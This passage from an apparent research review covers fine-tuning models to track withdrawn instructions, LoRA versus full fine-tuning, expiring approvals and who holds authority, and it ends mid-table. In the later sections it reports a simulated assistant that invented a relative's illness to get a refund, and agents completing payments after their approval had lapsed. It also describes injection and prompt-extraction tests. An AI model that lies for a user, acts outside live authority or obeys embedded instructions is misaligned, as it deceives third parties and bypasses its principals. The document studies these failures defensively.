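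The other reason lies in how the two training methods change the weights. Let x be the conversation, y⁺ a reply that passes and y⁻ one that relapses. SFT moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y⁺ | x)

which makes the whole of y⁺ more likely. Since all probabilities sum to 1, other replies become less likely overall, but nothing in this expression singles out y⁻. Most of what makes y⁺ a good reply is that it obeys the instructions in force, so this is mainly what the model learns to do more of. If y⁻ also obeys those instructions, it can become more likely as well.

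The preference stage minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

where π₀ is the frozen copy of the model, β is 0.1 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The resulting change in the weights is proportional to

∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)

What the two replies share largely cancels out. If both use five bullets and only y⁻ is in capitals, the remaining difference is mostly about capitals. Varshney and Yadav also added an SFT term for y⁺ at half weight. Each pair needs a reply that passes, so this stage can't learn from turns where the model always relapses either.

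They then varied the pairs to find out which part of the signal mattered. All the scores below are from the held-out set.

| Pairs used in stage three | Relapse | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| None (stage-two model) | 0.246 | 0.853 |
| All pairs, but half with the labels swapped | 0.242 | 0.849 |
| Only pairs about broken active instructions | 0.284 | 0.881 |
| Only pairs about relapse | 0.142 | 0.827 |
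| Both kinds | 0.094 | 0.834 |

Swapping half the labels removed the benefit, so extra training on the same conversations can't explain it. Training only on pairs about active instructions made relapse worse, as the surface-rule explanation predicts. Adding those pairs to the relapse pairs seems to have helped, but the combined run also had more pairs and 59 training steps instead of 41, which may account for some of the improvement.

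### What carried over to new types of instruction

Tracking transferred poorly. The share of exactly correct lists on held-out turns was 51% after stage two and still only 50% after stage three. If the held-out conversations draw evenly on all eighteen types, the chance that a list contains only trained types is 67% for lists covering one type, 43% for two and 27% for three. A model that was always right on the twelve trained types and always wrong on the other six could therefore plausibly score around 51%. Part of the failure may be trivial, because each entry needs the exact name of its type and the model had never been trained to produce the six new names.

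Obedience seems to have transferred better. Most of the stage-two model's relapses involved four types of instruction, and stage three cut relapse by more than half on each. Two of the four, a ban on digits and a fixed number of sentences, never appeared in training. This is some of the best evidence that narrow fine-tuning can teach a rule about withdrawal that extends beyond the training examples, although all the examples concern format.

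The main result held up fairly well when Varshney and Yadav tried to reproduce it. The "change from original" column gives the difference in relapse between the original and final models, with a 95% interval.

| Held-out test | Original | After stage two | After stage three | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first seed | 0.130 | 0.246 | 0.094 | −0.036 (−0.065 to −0.011) |
| Llama, second seed | 0.124 | 0.263 | 0.097 | −0.026 (−0.056 to 0.004) |
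| Llama, new phrasings and tasks | 0.168 | 0.268 | 0.134 | −0.034 (−0.068 to 0.000) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.220 | 0.144 | −0.086 (−0.118 to −0.053) |

The preference stage clearly reduced relapse compared with the stage-two model in all four tests. Compared with the original Llama model, the gain is small, and in two of the three Llama tests the interval reaches zero. For Llama, much of the preference stage's effect was to repair damage from the first two stages. Qwen relapsed more often to begin with, and SFT hardly changed its rate, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't always double relapse.

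The training that produced this improvement also lowered Llama's scores on other tests. On IFEval, a set of single requests with checkable instructions, its score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where instructions build up over three turns and the user never withdraws any, its third-turn score fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Most of the drop had already happened by the end of stage two, when the scores were 66.7% and 35.1%. Averaging the weights of the original and final models raised IFEval to 70.6% and Multi-IF to 40.7%, but relapse returned to 0.152.

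The users in these conversations withdraw instructions explicitly, and nobody else can change them. A manager who withdraws approval for a payment creates a similar problem, but it also involves tools, dates and several people with different powers.

### Keeping the list outside the model

A developer could also have ordinary software keep the list of active instructions and insert it into the conversation. Varshney and Yadav gave the original Llama model a correct list with every user message. Persistence on the held-out set rose to 0.877, higher than in the fully trained model, but relapse stayed at 0.148. When the inserted text also named the withdrawn instructions under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 0.380. Repeating an old instruction seems to have prompted this model to obey it, even under that heading.

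Zhu had much more success with a similar idea. Software compiled the active demands into a single new specification, and the check then found no relapses in 2,968 programs by Qwen3-8B. Zhu's specification probably worked better because it replaced the conversation, including the withdrawn demand. Varshney and Yadav added their list to the conversation, which still contained the old instruction and the model's earlier replies.

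Zhu's approach had drawbacks too. Between 6.7% and 10.6% of the replies contained code that the checking software couldn't read, and each completed task took 1.49 times as many tokens. A simpler version left the conversation in place and added one sentence saying that the demand no longer applied. This cut relapse from 0.135 to 0.087, while an irrelevant sentence of similar length left it at 0.140. Naming a withdrawn demand helped in Zhu's test, although it had hurt in Varshney and Yadav's. The models, tasks and wording all differed, so a developer would have to test such a reminder before relying on it.

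### Learning a procedure from example conversations

In StateWise, the state is a list that the user edits openly. An assistant often has to track something less explicit, such as how far it has got in a procedure. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model to do this, and whether LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning.

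The training data was based on flowcharts for three kinds of customer conversation: booking travel, solving problems with Zoom, and handling an insurance claim. The first two flowcharts have 14 steps each and the third has 55. At certain points, the next step depends on what has happened so far. For instance, a travel agent should present destinations only once it knows enough about what the customer wants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations that followed paths through each flowchart. The models were trained only on the dialogue, so they had to learn the procedure from the examples.

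For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 200 customers per model and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table gives the scores for task success, which measures whether the agent correctly followed the procedure to a suitable ending.

| Task | Model | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom | Qwen3-8B | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
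| Insurance | Qwen3-8B | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

Ranks 16 and 64 did no better on the travel task, scoring 2.50 and 2.44. More than 95% of the LoRA conversations at every rank still reached an ending, but according to Dennis and colleagues, the models skipped decisions or ended before they had the information they needed. A developer who counted only completed conversations would have seen almost no difference from full fine-tuning.

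### Lower loss and worse conversations

Among the travel models, LoRA at rank 32 reached an average loss of 0.81 nats per token on held-out conversations after three passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 0.89. Surprisingly, LoRA did worse at the task despite its lower loss, with a task success score of 2.54 compared with 4.11 for full fine-tuning.

The earlier calculation about cues shows how this could happen. Over a 40-token reply, an advantage of 0.08 nats per token adds up to 3.2 nats. A model that guesses between two possible next steps adds 0.69 nats to its loss on that decision. It could guess at every branch and still have the lower loss if it predicted the agent's wording a little better. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest that LoRA fitted local patterns in the text but not the link between state and action.

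Their evidence for the second half of this explanation is weaker. They point out that LoRA's loss on the last four turns, where the accumulated state matters most, rose from 0.92 after the third pass to 0.97 after the sixth. But full fine-tuning had a higher loss on those turns after every pass, including 1.00 after the sixth. If loss on late turns measured how well a model tracked the state, LoRA would have tracked it better than full fine-tuning after every pass.

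Two models with similar losses can also differ in how well they recover from their own mistakes. Loss is calculated on recorded conversations, where the model predicts each reply from a history in which all the earlier replies were correct. With a live customer, the model's own replies become part of the history, and if it skips a question early on, it has to continue from a situation it may never have seen in training.

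The puzzle might also have a simpler explanation, which is ordinary overfitting. Dennis and colleagues trained for 20 passes and, for full fine-tuning, chose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest held-out loss. They don't describe doing this for LoRA, and they give 20 passes as LoRA's training length. LoRA's loss had already risen from 0.81 to 0.86 by the sixth pass. If they tested the weights from the twentieth pass, the model that did badly with customers was not the one with a loss of 0.81, and its loss may well have been higher than that of full fine-tuning.

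### Does a procedure need a high-rank update?

Dennis and colleagues conclude that LoRA failed because the task needs a larger kind of change than LoRA can make. To support this, they subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and examined the difference, ΔW, for each weight matrix. Any such matrix is a sum of simple rank-one pieces with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. The share of the total captured by the strongest r pieces is

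share(r) = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

For r = 128, the average share was 42.5% on travel, 50.8% on Zoom and 43.0% on insurance. No other matrix of rank 128 can come closer to ΔW by this measure, so even a perfect adapter of that rank would miss about half of the full update. Dennis and colleagues take this as proof that no learning rate or optimiser could fix LoRA.

The mathematics correctly limits how closely an adapter can copy one particular update, but the task may have many other solutions. Nothing in full fine-tuning favours a low-rank solution, and its optimiser can change millions of weights with little effect on behaviour.

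The share of an update that an adapter captures may be a poor measure of how well the adapter reproduces the update's effect. As an artificial example, suppose that the update to a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns consists of one useful piece of strength 1 and random noise spread evenly over all the entries, and that the noise has the same total squared size as the useful piece. A rank-one adapter that copied the useful piece exactly would capture about half of the update. But for an input of length 1 in the direction that matters, the useful piece changes the output by 1 and the noise changes it by only about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so leaving out the noise barely affects the output.

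To check whether the rest of the update matters, Dennis and colleagues could keep only the strongest 128 components of each ΔW, add them to the original weights and run the same customer conversations. If task success stayed near 4, the procedure would not need the rest. If it collapsed, their claim would be much stronger, although some other low-rank solution might still exist.

Earlier work also suggests caution, because full fine-tuning can produce high-rank updates in areas where LoRA sometimes does just as well. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the findings. Capturing 90% of the full fine-tuning update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Yet LoRA at rank 256 caught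 up with full fine-tuning when the training data consisted of instructions and answers, though not when the model continued its general pretraining.

### The dispute over LoRA's capacity

The results in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) point in the opposite direction from those of Dennis and colleagues. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned for each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning, provided the adapters covered all the layers and had enough adjustable values to store the information in the dataset. Once an adapter reached its capacity, its loss fell more slowly than that of full fine-tuning.

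Dennis and colleagues met the first condition, and a rough estimate suggests they met the second. Thinking Machines cites a capacity of about 2 bits per adjustable value, so the rank-16 travel adapter, with 13 million values, could store about 26 million bits. Even if each of the 1,912 travel conversations had 2,000 tokens, with 2 bits of new information per token, the data would contain under 8 million bits. LoRA also had a low held-out loss at rank 32, which would be unlikely if the adapter had run out of capacity.

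This doesn't settle the dispute, because Thinking Machines measured its supervised runs only by loss. LoRA also had the better loss on the travel task, but it then did much worse with customers. The reinforcement learning experiments measured behaviour, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. But those models solved mathematics problems stated in full in the prompt, and Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt taught them only about 1 bit. Neither is true of learning a 55-step procedure from written examples.

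In StateWise, Varshney and Yadav also trained their model with LoRA, and it learned to write exact lists for most familiar turns. This is limited evidence in LoRA's favor. It shows that LoRA can learn at least one kind of state tracking, but they did not train a model with full fine-tuning for comparison.

### One learning rate

Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for LoRA (2 × 10⁻⁴) and one for full fine-tuning (2 × 10⁻⁵). The tenfold ratio agrees with what Thinking Machines found, but either rate could still be wrong for the task.

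Alderete and colleagues started with the same two learning rates when they trained a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts. At those rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.06 percentage points. They then used the same search to find the best rate for each method, and each was a quarter of the original. At the new rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. The original rates had hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning.

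That model was small, its task was classification, and its LoRA updates were scaled by a larger multiplier than Dennis and colleagues used. The original gap was also far smaller than the one on the travel task. The result shows that an untuned learning rate can create a gap between the methods, but it doesn't show that this caused the gap on the travel task.

The choice of learning rate could also explain why travel scores fell at higher ranks. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a weight matrix, where B and A are the two thin matrices, r is the rank and α is a constant. BA is a sum of r pieces, whose expected contributions are equal at the first training step. Thinking Machines kept α at 32, so dividing by r made the first change about the same size at every rank. Dennis and colleagues set α to 2r, which fixes the multiplier at 2. The first change therefore grows with the rank and is eight times as large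 at rank 128 as at rank 16, so a learning rate that suits rank 16 could be too high for rank 128. On Zoom and insurance, however, rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32, so the learning rate can't fully explain how scores changed with rank.

Dennis and colleagues reply that LoRA's held-out loss had already reached its minimum and started to rise, so a different learning rate wouldn't have helped. But the minimum at one rate doesn't show what the minimum would be at another. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on mathematics, using LoRA at rank 128 and a batch size of 16. The model scored 20.0% at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 11.2% at a tenth of that rate and 1.5% at ten times that rate. Dennis and colleagues' rate was close to the best in this case, so it isn't obviously a bad choice. With a batch size of 128, though, the same rate gave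 15.9% and a higher one gave 20.3%. Lee and colleagues also found that 46 of 64 studies of LoRA methods had reported results at a fixed learning rate. Their experiments compare versions of LoRA with each other, not with full fine-tuning.

### The judge and the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations, played the customers and scored the results. A model that picked up more of Claude's style might have received higher scores for that reason alone. Dennis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 score the same conversations. Full fine-tuning still scored higher than LoRA on every criterion, but by a much smaller margin. The table shows the average margin across the five criteria, calculated from the published scores.

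| Task | Rank 32, Claude | Rank 32, GPT-4.1 | Rank 128, Claude | Rank 128, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 1.94 | 0.84 | 2.25 | 1.29 |
| Zoom | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Insurance | 2.17 | 0.85 | 1.93 | 0.66 |

These averages barely support the claim that LoRA falls further behind as procedures get more complex. At rank 32, GPT-4.1's scores showed almost the same gap on the 14-step travel task as on the 55-step insurance task, and at rank 128 both judges' scores showed a larger gap on travel. The travel models were also smaller and came from an older Qwen generation, so the tasks differ in more than complexity. A program that compared each conversation with the flowchart, step by step, would be a more reliable measure than either judge.

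The test used new customers but the same flowcharts the models had trained on. A score of 4.47 on insurance shows that full fine-tuning can teach a model a long procedure well enough to apply it to new customers. It doesn't show whether the model could follow a changed procedure, such as one in which the insurer requires a police report before it discusses a settlement. It also doesn't show whether the model would choose a different next step if an earlier fact changed but the customer's last message stayed the same. Both abilities matter for an assistant that handles approvals, and full fine-tuning might fail to teach either.

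## Permissions, offers and facts that expire

An approval that ends at noon expires without any message in the conversation, whereas a user who withdraws an instruction sends one. To follow a rule that can expire this way, an assistant has to work out its validity window, which is the period or condition within which a permission, offer or fact holds, and check whether the present moment falls inside it.

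### The steps of a validity check

Suppose the finance manager, who works in Madrid, writes at 09:00 one summer day, "You can pay the Northfield invoice until noon." Later, a colleague who can request payments but not approve them writes, "Pay the invoice." The assistant's clock tool reports Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is two hours behind Madrid in summer. The request arrives at 11:50 in one version of the conversation and at 12:10 in the other, so the two versions are a flip pair.

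| Step | Request at 11:50 | Request at 12:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the current time | 09:50 UTC | 10:10 UTC |
| Find the start and end of the window | 09:00 to noon, Madrid time | 09:00 to noon, Madrid time |
| Convert units and time zones | 11:50 in Madrid | 12:10 in Madrid |
| Compare | Ten minutes left | Ten minutes late |
| Act or ask | Pay | Ask for a new approval |

The comparison in the fourth step is

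start ≤ now < end

On this reading, a payment at exactly 12:00 is late. Some people would read "until noon" differently, so a test should avoid payments at exactly 12:00 unless the policy specifies whether they are late. If the manager had written "for the next 180 minutes", the assistant would also have to calculate the end time.

An error at any step can produce a wrong action:

| Step | Error | At 11:50 | At 12:10 |
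|---|---|---|---|
| Find the time | Takes the time of the manager's message as the present | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
| Find the window | Uses another supplier's approval, which ends at 11:00 | Asks (wrong) | Asks |
| Convert | Compares the UTC time directly with noon in Madrid | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
| Compare | Confuses "before the end" with "after the end" | Asks (wrong) | Pays (wrong) |
| Act or ask | Knows at 12:10 that the approval has ended, but pays anyway | Pays | Pays (wrong) |

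Three of these errors lead to the same pair of actions, so the actions alone don't identify the cause. A tester can ask the assistant what time it is in Madrid, when the approval ends, and whether it covers a payment now. If the assistant has no access to a clock, the problem is availability. If it has a working clock but gives a wrong answer, the problem is probably tracking. If it answers all three questions correctly and still makes the payment at 12:10, the problem is probably obedience.

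### When every expired case contains the word "expired"

Training data about expiry can teach the same kind of shortcut as the "please pay" examples. If every expired case contains the word "expired", perhaps because a lookup tool returns "status: expired", the model can learn to ask when that word appears and pay when it doesn't, without checking the time. Test conversations from the same generator wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would contain the same cue.

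The noon pair exposes the shortcut because neither version contains the word, and the model pays in both. A fuller test varies the word and the time independently:

| Earlier message | Request at 11:50 | Request at 12:10 |
|---|---|---|
| "You can pay until noon" | Pay | Ask |
| "Monday's approval has expired, but you can pay until noon today" | Pay | Ask |

A model that follows the shortcut pays in both cells of the top row and asks in both cells of the bottom row, so it is right in two of the four cells. One of its errors is an unauthorised payment and the other is an unnecessary question.

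Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, found that a test can miss a related failure when its wording makes changes obvious. In conversations Patel generated, each changed fact was stated explicitly in the form "X now Y", and leading models with the whole history in view answered every question about these changes correctly. On real conversations, where people mention changes less directly, three OpenAI models scored between 82% and 92%. Patel had not fine-tuned these models, so the result does not show how training creates the weakness.

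### Windows that end by the clock, by an event or by a newer fact

An assistant can check the noon approval against a clock, but to know whether it may still act under "Pay Northfield's invoices until Mara is back", it needs evidence of whether Mara has returned. Her calendar might give a planned date, but she could return earlier or later. The assistant also can't assume she is still away just because nobody has mentioned her.

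Other facts have no end date and hold until a newer fact replaces them. For example, a supplier's bank details stay correct until the supplier changes banks. A model needs different information to recognize each kind of ending, and different cues can mislead it.

| What ends the window | Example | What the assistant must find out | A misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock | "Until noon" | The time in the right zone | The word "expired" about an older approval |
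| An event | "Until Mara is back" | Whether Mara has returned | "Mara will be back on Thursday" |
| A newer fact | New bank details | The latest details for this supplier | The latest details in the conversation, which belong to another supplier |

One approval can have several possible endings, and whichever comes first ends it:

valid(t) = (start ≤ t < end) and (no ending event by t) and (no replacement by t)

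Software often checks only whether a permission's time limit has passed. Many systems give an agent an access token, a digital credential that works for a limited time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a credential can still work after the task it was meant for has ended. A proper check would also cover when the approval was given, how long the task lasts, how often the agent has already acted and whether anyone has revoked the permission. But if a system asks for approval too often, tired users may respond with a broad "remember my approval".

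The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few studies deal directly with an agent's permissions. Those studies offer ways to grant and check a permission, but almost no ways to make it expire. If the software can't do that, the model itself has to detect that Mara is back.

### Does a model notice that time has passed?

The result of a tool call also has a validity window, though it is usually unstated. Yesterday's baggage policy is probably still correct, but yesterday's share price is not. Cheng and colleagues tested judgments about whether a result is still valid, and no score was above 65%. They built the test much like a set of flip pairs, giving each of 1,864 conversations three different time gaps before the user's last message. The gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for a stock market order book, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for an airline's baggage policy.

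At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each version. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions, out of 5,592, on which the judges clearly agreed. They also told GPT-4o, which generated the conversations from hand-written examples, to leave words such as "still" out of the last message because they could give the answer away.

The score averages two success rates:

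score = ½ × (share of stale cases with a new tool call + share of fresh cases with a direct answer)

A model that always calls the tool therefore scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it. When timestamps were added, most models called tools more often in both stale and fresh cases, but became only slightly better at telling the two apart.

Difficulty with date arithmetic explains little of this. When the software stated the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most 4 percentage points. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may treat more turns as a sign that more time has passed. An office assistant that did this might hesitate to pay at 11:50 after a long discussion but pay at 12:10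 after a short one.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. Six Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in only 1% to 3% of their reasoning traces. A general reminder to consider elapsed time barely changed the scores. More detailed instructions with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others.

Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used a form of DPO to train five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios, then tested them on 26 others. All five improved substantially. The same conversation could call for different actions depending on how much time had passed, so a model couldn't always succeed by reading the wording alone. This is good evidence that small models can learn to use elapsed time in new domains. But the right answers came from people's sense of how quickly facts go out of date, so the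 test doesn't show whether these models would respect a stated limit such as "until noon".

### Keeping up with facts that change

Patel studied facts that expire when a newer fact arrives. All 78 questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations with assistants, and concerned a fact that had changed between sessions. In one condition, the model saw every relevant session when it answered. In the other, it read one session at a time and rewrote a set of notes limited to 300 characters. It never saw the earlier sessions again and had to answer from the notes.

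| Model | All sessions in view | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| gpt-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| gpt-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

The models usually interpreted a change correctly when it appeared in their input, but often failed to preserve it in their notes. Patel then tested gpt-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions with longer histories, and accuracy fell from 68% with about 2 sessions to 28% with about 48. *MoM* (2026), which also uses LongMemEval, explains that the short version keeps only the sessions that contain evidence for the answer, 1.9 on average, while the long version averages 47.7. The longer histories therefore added distracting material but no further changes to the fact in question.

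To check whether the notes were too short, Patel raised the limit to about 7,150 characters, in proportion to the longer history. Accuracy stayed at 28%, as four questions went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. With so few questions, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the extra space runs from −22 to +22 percentage points. The larger notes clearly didn't recover all 40 points the model had lost, but they could have recovered some of them.

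Long histories don't always cause such a collapse. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) kept all earlier conversations in the model's context and stated changes explicitly, as in "I now prefer X instead of Y". Accuracy on changed facts started at 96–98% and was still 85–92% after 300 conversations. Stating changes explicitly and not relying on notes probably both helped, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each contributed.

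Patel's accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error. A model can give the old value, or it can lose the fact, as gpt-5.4 did when it answered that it had no information about where someone called Rachel had moved. An office assistant that loses a supplier's bank details will probably ask for them, but one that uses the old details may pay into the wrong account.

*TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark, therefore counts current and outdated answers separately. It also includes pairs of facts that look like an update but are both true. A second approval for a different invoice would be such a case, because the first approval still stands.

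*TASK Memory* (2026) shows why it matters to count both outdated and correct answers. With one version of the paper's memory system, Llama-3.1-8B gave the outdated value for 13.3% of revised facts. When the system automatically linked each revision to the fact it replaced, that figure fell to zero, but correct answers also fell, from 70.0% to 59.3%. With Qwen3-8B, the same change cut outdated answers from 53.3% to 8.7% and raised correct ones from 33.3% to 79.3%.

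### What reinforcement learning changed

Patel also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to keep better notes. The training used 2,000 generated conversations of six to eight sessions, in which a fact changed among unrelated remarks. The model earned a reward if its final answer gave the fact's current value. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and training stopped after 175 steps because almost every attempt succeeded, which left few differences to learn from.

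On the 78 real questions, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This is weak evidence of a real gain. If the trained model kept all seven original correct answers and added six, a standard paired test gives p = 0.03. If it lost even one of the seven, p rises to 0.07. Patel acknowledges that this was a single run and points to the steady rise at the end, from 7 correct at step 100 to 10 at step 150 and 13 at step 175. But these checkpoints come from the same run, so they can't show whether another seed would give the same result.

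The training data may also have contained a surface cue. Patel prints two example conversations, and all three updates in them contain the word "now", as in "I'm in Atlanta now". If the other training conversations were similar, the model could have learned to copy whatever came with that word into its notes. This would work less well on real conversations, where people announce changes in more varied ways. The real conversations may also have been harder for such a small model in other ways. Testing the trained model on generated conversations without "now" would help separate these explanations.

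### Approvals that lapse between the check and the action

An assistant can do every step correctly at 11:59 and still miss a 12:00 deadline if the payment goes through at 12:01. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this problem in five simulated control systems, including a wireless network and a job scheduler. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when first checked were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later.

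Their remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, estimates how long an approval will last:

estimated lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

For example, suppose an action is acceptable only while the network loses at most 10% of its data packets. If the current loss is 6% and has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step, the estimated lifetime is four steps. The shield would block an action that takes eight steps to arrive and use a fallback instead. The full method also caps the lifetime and keeps the divisor, here the rate of change, above zero.

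With the shield, the share of approvals that lapsed before use fell to between 0% and 1.8%. This figure alone doesn't prove the shield is useful, because blocking more actions also lowers it. A simpler rule that considered only the distance from the limit reached 0% in every system. But in the wireless network, that rule reduced average reward from −960 to −1,050, while the shield kept it at −960. Shraga and colleagues compared the loss of reward in only one system. The approvals came from a reference program, so the experiment doesn't show how well the shield works with a language model as the approver. An approval's lifetime is also only an estimate, and a sudden change could still make the approval invalid.

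The noon approval has a known end, so nobody needs to estimate its lifetime, but the "freshness contract" that Shraga and colleagues propose still applies. Each approval should come with a record of the action and context checked, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and a fallback. The approval's age counts from the observation, not from the approver's decision. If the assistant read the clock at 11:58 and the payment takes three minutes, it should ask for an extension before paying.

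The service that makes the payment can also recheck the approval at the last moment. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested five models on tasks in which an approval or another relevant fact could change after the model had seen it. The prompt stated the authorization rule. When they weren't notified of a change, all five models usually completed the task, even when they could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these unauthorized actions for three models and fewer for the other two. In tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, some changes happened after the model's last turn. No training could have helped the model catch those changes, but the receiving service could still refuse the action.

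### After the deadline

Once a deadline has passed, the right response also depends on what the user wants. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a simulated example. A train operator cancelled a journey on 7 September, and the passenger had 28 days, until 5 October, to claim her £350 back. On 12 October, she told her assistant to "try everything possible" and then became unavailable.

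All six assistants asked the passenger's bank to reverse the payment, and none succeeded. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the passenger's mother was ill and falsely gave this as the reason for the late claim. Each assistant ran only once, as TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* notes, so these differences don't support a ranking.

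The test also doesn't show that the assistants failed to notice the deadline. They saw the simulated time before every call, and GPT-6 Astra asked the rail regulator whether the deadline could be challenged. The passenger's instruction made it reasonable to ask for an exception, but not to invent a reason for the delay. To test the expiry rule, Vals AI could add a run with the same instruction on 28 September, when an ordinary claim was still possible. An assistant that understood the deadline would submit the claim in September and openly request an exception in October.

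## Who has granted what authority to whom

An approval can still be valid without covering what the assistant is about to do. It may be for another supplier's invoice, or come from someone with no authority over payments. So before acting, the assistant has to work out who has authorized whom to do what.

### The fields of a grant

A grant is a permission from someone entitled to give it. It has a grantor, a recipient, an action, an object and a limit, and it is either live or no longer live. If the finance manager writes to the assistant, "You can pay Northfield's invoices up to €2,000 until Friday", the message supplies all of these. An action is authorised only if one grant matches it in every field:

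authorised(a) = there is a grant g such that, for every field k, g matches a in k

Swapping the two conditions gives a similar-looking but wrong check, in which each field must match some grant, but not necessarily the same one. Suppose the manager has also approved invoices from another supplier, Halden, up to €10,000 until Friday. On Thursday, a Northfield invoice for €6,000 arrives.

| Field | What the payment needs | Northfield approval | Halden approval |
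|---|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The finance manager | Matches | Matches |
| Recipient | The assistant | Matches | Matches |
| Action | Pay | Matches | Matches |
| Object | A Northfield invoice | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Limit | €6,000 | Doesn't match | Matches |
| Live | On Thursday | Matches | Matches |

Every row contains a match, but neither approval covers the payment, so the assistant should ask. Santos-Grueiro calls the mistake of combining matches from separate approvals "evidence pooling". The examples are all constructed, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) defines authorisation as a match between a user's permissions and those the task requires. It similarly warns of "valid but wrong permissions".

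Two grants can properly work together when one person delegates to another. For example, the owner of a file might put a deputy in charge of sharing it, and the deputy might then tell the assistant to send it to the auditor. The deputy's grant still has to match in every field. The owner's grant entitles the deputy to give that permission, so it must also cover this file and this kind of sharing.

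### The same sentence from two sources

Ines has an account with the assistant and owns a folder of price lists. The sentence "Share the price folder with Dana at Brightwell" could come from Ines or appear in an email from a Brightwell employee that she forwards to the assistant.

| Where the sentence appears | What else is true | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's own message | She owns the folder | Share it |
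| The forwarded email | Ines asks only for a summary | Summarise the email and don't share |
| The forwarded email | Ines adds "Please do what they ask" | Share it |
| Ines's own message | A colleague owns the folder and hasn't agreed | Ask the colleague |

The top two rows are a flip pair. A model that never acts on anything in an email would pass both but fail the third row. A model that obeys whatever Ines types would also pass both but fail the fourth. The assistant has to know both who wrote a sentence and what that person is allowed to decide.

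### Stand-ins for authority

In training data, instructions from people with the authority to give them may differ from other instructions in ways unrelated to authority. They may always come first, concern certain tasks, or sound more confident. A model can learn to judge authority by any of these cues.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in models trained to distinguish system messages, which carry the developer's instructions, from user messages, which carry what the user types. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it that system messages outrank user messages. They then tested it with a system message containing an instruction to refuse certain requests, and an added sentence that lifted the restriction. Only the developer may lift the restriction, so the right response depends on whether the added sentence is in the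 system message or the user message.

The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. Fine-tuning almost removed the model's sensitivity to where the sentence came from, but a test that put the sentence only in user messages would have shown a nearly perfect score.

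Their main experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples. In each example, the user's text could be read as either an instruction or material for the system's task, and the correct response treated it as material. In one example, the task in the system message was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct response was "Hypothetical".

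They then tested the model as a password checker, with user messages that tried to make it reveal its instructions or grant access improperly. The table shows how often the model responded correctly after different kinds of training.

| Test set | Original model | First dataset | With swapped examples | First dataset, with position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing instructions, Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
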